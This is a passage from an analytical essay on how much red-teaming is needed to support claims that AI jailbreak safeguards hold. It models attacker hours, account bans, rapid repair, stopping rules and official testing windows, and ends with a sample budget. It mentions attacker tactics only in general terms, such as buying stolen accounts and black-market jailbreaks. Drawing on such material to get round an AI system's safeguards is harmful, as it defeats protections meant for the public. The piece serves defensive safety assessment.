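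The timing of successful attacks is also informative. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a method from medical statistics for handling patients who are still alive when a study ends. It records the first attack strategy that worked for each harmful request, keeps requests that no strategy broke within the budget in the calculation, and measures the area under the discovery curve. If two models each comply with eight out of ten requests, but one does so at the first strategy and the other at the tenth, their final attack success rates are the same but the areas differ greatly.

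### Bans and repairs

Account bans reduce the hours that attackers can spend searching. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded hours, because actually banning them would waste their time. A separate team measures the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

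If an attacker loses an account after every 5 hours of searching and takes 10 hours to get another, then 1,000 hours of effort include only about 333 hours of searching. The time testers must spend then falls from 58,000 hours to about 19,300. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so they don't measure how much time attackers lose replacing accounts. That loss would be small for anyone who can buy stolen accounts in bulk, and zero for attackers who finish developing their method on another model.

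Fast repair changes a different assumption, that one successful jailbreak is enough for an attacker. In the same example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreak it has detected, bought or seen online, and a novice can use only about three answers a day. A jailbreak therefore gives a novice about three usable answers before it stops working. If repairs force attackers to find several jailbreaks, the red-teaming burden falls steeply.

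| Separate jailbreaks needed | Testers' hours per attacker hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 |

These figures depend on the assumptions that the developer notices each jailbreak and that finding one doesn't make the next easier. Neither is safe, as the failed repairs to KataGo showed. Developers still rely on fast repair. For example, Anthropic's 2025 plan for stricter safeguards included rapid response, along with access controls and a bug bounty. Before a developer claims one of the lower ratios, it should have testers attack each repair with variations on the jailbreak that prompted it.

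### Two rules for deciding when to stop

Most real searches do find flaws, and a manager then has to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. Good–Turing estimation estimates the chance that the next report will name a new flaw as the share of existing reports that name a flaw no other report names. This works because each of those reports would name a new flaw if it were set aside and compared with the rest.

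Suppose testers have filed 200 valid reports, and 24 of them describe a flaw that no other report mentions. The next valid report then has about a 12 percent chance (24/200) of describing a new flaw. If each valid report takes 10 hours of searching at $100 an hour, finding the next new flaw will cost about $8,300. After 400 reports, perhaps only 8 describe a flaw that no other report mentions. The chance is then about 2 percent, and the next new flaw will cost about $50,000. A developer that values a new flaw at $20,000 should stop when the chance falls to 5 percent.

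Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating program behaviors like species in an ecological survey. It cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* samples, so with 200 reports the typical error is at most about seven percentage points. The method can also help when testers have found no flaws, because the chance of seeing any new behavior is an upper limit on the chance of seeing a new error (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). If testers make 10,000 attempts and five produce a type of response that appears only once, the next attempt has about a 0.05 percent chance of producing a new type of response, whether or not it is a break.

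Repairing a flaw also doesn't lower the Good–Turing estimate of how often testers will find new ones. If testers find one flaw, once, in 3,700 hours and the developer repairs it, the estimate is still one new flaw per 3,700 hours.

The method assumes that reports are independent draws from the same process. A contestant who submits one template 50 times makes the search look finished, so the developer should count each person only once per flaw. Bounties that pay only the first finder make the search look less complete than it is, because people hold back duplicates and too many flaws appear to have a single finder.

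Capture–recapture needs two teams that search the same target separately. Suppose one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found half of the flaws on the second team's list. If that list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team found half of those too, so there are 60 in all. Together the teams found 40, which leaves 20. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 40 to about 80, even if the assumptions hold.

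Two red teams usually share blind spots, so estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between their lists can give too low a figure. Suppose the target has 120 flaws, but people with the teams' training can notice only 60. If one team finds 30 of those and the other finds 20, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 40 flaws between them, so they would conclude that 20 remained, when the true number was 80. The estimate can be too low even if both teams can notice every flaw. Suppose there are 10 easy flaws that both teams always find and 200 hard ones, of which the first team finds a tenth and the second a twentieth. The lists again have 30 and 20 entries, with about 11 in common, so the estimate is about 55, but the true total is 210.

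A developer can reduce this error by choosing teams with different training, methods and AI tools. But it shouldn't divide the target between them, because teams searching different parts would have few finds in common, and the estimate would be too high. Since shared blind spots are the more likely problem, a capture–recapture total is best treated as a minimum, which makes it a safer basis for continuing a search than for ending one.

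### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one that Clymer and colleagues sketch depends on how much time the safeguards add to an attack and how many attackers would give up as a result. It does not require testers to prove that a jailbreak is nearly impossible.

Threat experts first estimate how many people attempt a given kind of harm each year, how long they are willing to work at it, and how their chance of success rises with time when using the model without safeguards. The red team's curves show how much extra time it takes to get each answer past the safeguards, and the developer lengthens the attackers' estimated timetable to match.

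For example, suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If the curves show that getting the answers despite the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days in total. Suppose also that ten people try each year, that half would work for 30 days but only one in twenty for 90 days, and that one in ten of those who finish succeeds. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from one every two years to one every twenty. The developer multiplies the reduced rate by the damage each success would do and subtracts the risk that would exist if the model had never been released.

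This approach can be much cheaper than the 58-to-1 test. Ten testers who each spend 60 eight-hour days on the safeguards work 4,800 hours, which costs $480,000 at $100 an hour. The testers also need the right incentives, so Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for raising the measured risk, drop those who perform much worse than the others, and not hire anyone who owns shares in the developer.

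Testing continues after launch, because far more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. The red team watches the internet and buys jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, and the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was fast enough. That result depends on attackers needing a long time to do harm. Clymer and colleagues say the approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do harm.

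They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, which seems right. Testers can measure the 60 days, but estimates of the number of attackers and their patience come from expert judgment. If the share willing to work for 90 days were one in five instead of one in twenty, the risk in the example would be four times as high, and no amount of red-teaming would reveal the mistake. The method's strength is that people can see and dispute these guesses, which a bare count of hours leaves out.

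### What official testing windows allow

The European Commission's Code asks developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaking in as much depth as their safety claims require. It gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most evaluations, and that time has to cover designing, running, debugging and analyzing the tests. Evaluators should have a doctorate or recognized publications, experience in designing a widely used evaluation, or three years of relevant work. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators in most cases and provide adequate staff and computing, but the Code doesn't specify how many people are adequate.

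Outside testers have often had less time. Charnock and colleagues report that those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 got one week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that sets up a voluntary system for giving the US government early access to AI models (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Developers may share their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Pillsbury says this means release to "other trusted partners", which can come before the public launch. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), notes that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond and that developers may learn little about how the government tests their models.

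Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so 20 testers working eight hours a day would supply about 3,360 hours. The table shows how much attack effort testing periods like this would cover under the 58-to-1 rule if the testers found nothing.

| Window | Working days | Hours from 20 testers | Attackers' hours covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 | 800 | 14 |
| EU Code | 20 | 3,200 | 55 |
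| US order, at most | 21 | 3,360 | 58 |

If each tester needs 20 hours to learn the system, the last figure falls to 51. Covering 1,000 attacker hours in 21 working days would take about 345 testers, even with no learning time. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change during the window, which would mean some of the hours were spent testing a version that nobody will use.

Other rules require outside scrutiny without specifying how much. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, and many developers' own safety frameworks promise third-party evaluations "where appropriate". That wording doesn't specify a number of hours or testers, so two companies could both keep the promise with budgets that differ a hundredfold.

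### A sample budget

Suppose a developer wants 95 percent confidence that ordinary attackers who spend 1,000 hours will have at most a 5 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in one subject, such as biology. The developer has 21 working days and a frozen copy of the model. Account bans triple the time that attackers need, so their 1,000 hours amount to 333 hours of searching. The testers therefore need to search for the equivalent of 19,300 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

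| Item | Assumptions | Cost | Attacker-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 people, 168 hours each at $200, of which 20 hours each go to learning; each remaining hour is worth 10 attacker hours | $336,000 | 14,800 |
| Crowd prizes | 6,000 hours at $25; each hour is worth one attacker hour | $150,000 | 6,000 |
| Crowd platform and judging | Fixed cost | $100,000 | – |
| Automated search | 58 times the $5,000 that an attacker might spend on computing | $290,000 | Counted separately |
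| Checking and repairs | 4 staff, 168 hours each at $150 | $101,000 | – |
| Reserve for retesting | 25 percent of the above | $244,000 | – |
| Total | | About $1.2 million | 20,800 |

The crowd's learning time counts in full because ordinary attackers also have to learn the system. The prize rate is higher than the $15 an hour in Anthropic's public challenge because the developer can't rely on participants being as enthusiastic again. The amount for automated search comes from applying the 58-to-1 rule to dollars instead of hours, assuming that the developer's tools find as much per dollar as an attacker's. The developer should divide the experts into two teams of five that work separately and use different AI tools, so it can compare their lists of partial successes.

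The assumptions about the value of an expert's hour and the effect of bans have the least evidence. The next table shows how many attacker hours the same $1.2 million would cover if those assumptions were different.

| Value of an expert hour | Bans triple attackers' time | Bans add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacker hours | 1,080 | 360 |
| 3 attacker hours | 540 | 180 |
| 1 attacker hour | 390 | 130 |

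The budget therefore supports a claim about anywhere from 130 to 1,080 attacker hours. Measuring these two values would be worth part of the budget. The developer could give some experts only the access attackers have and compare their results with those of the other experts, and could pay a small team to test the bans.

The plan also assumes that the testers find nothing, which is unlikely with experts this good. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If the experts find a universal jailbreak, the developer has to repair it, and strictly speaking only the hours after the last repair count toward the claim. If the last repair comes halfway through testing, the remaining hours cover about 540 attacker hours instead of 1,080, and the reserve pays for only part of the difference. A developer with a fixed launch date would have to publish the weaker claim or delay the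 launch.
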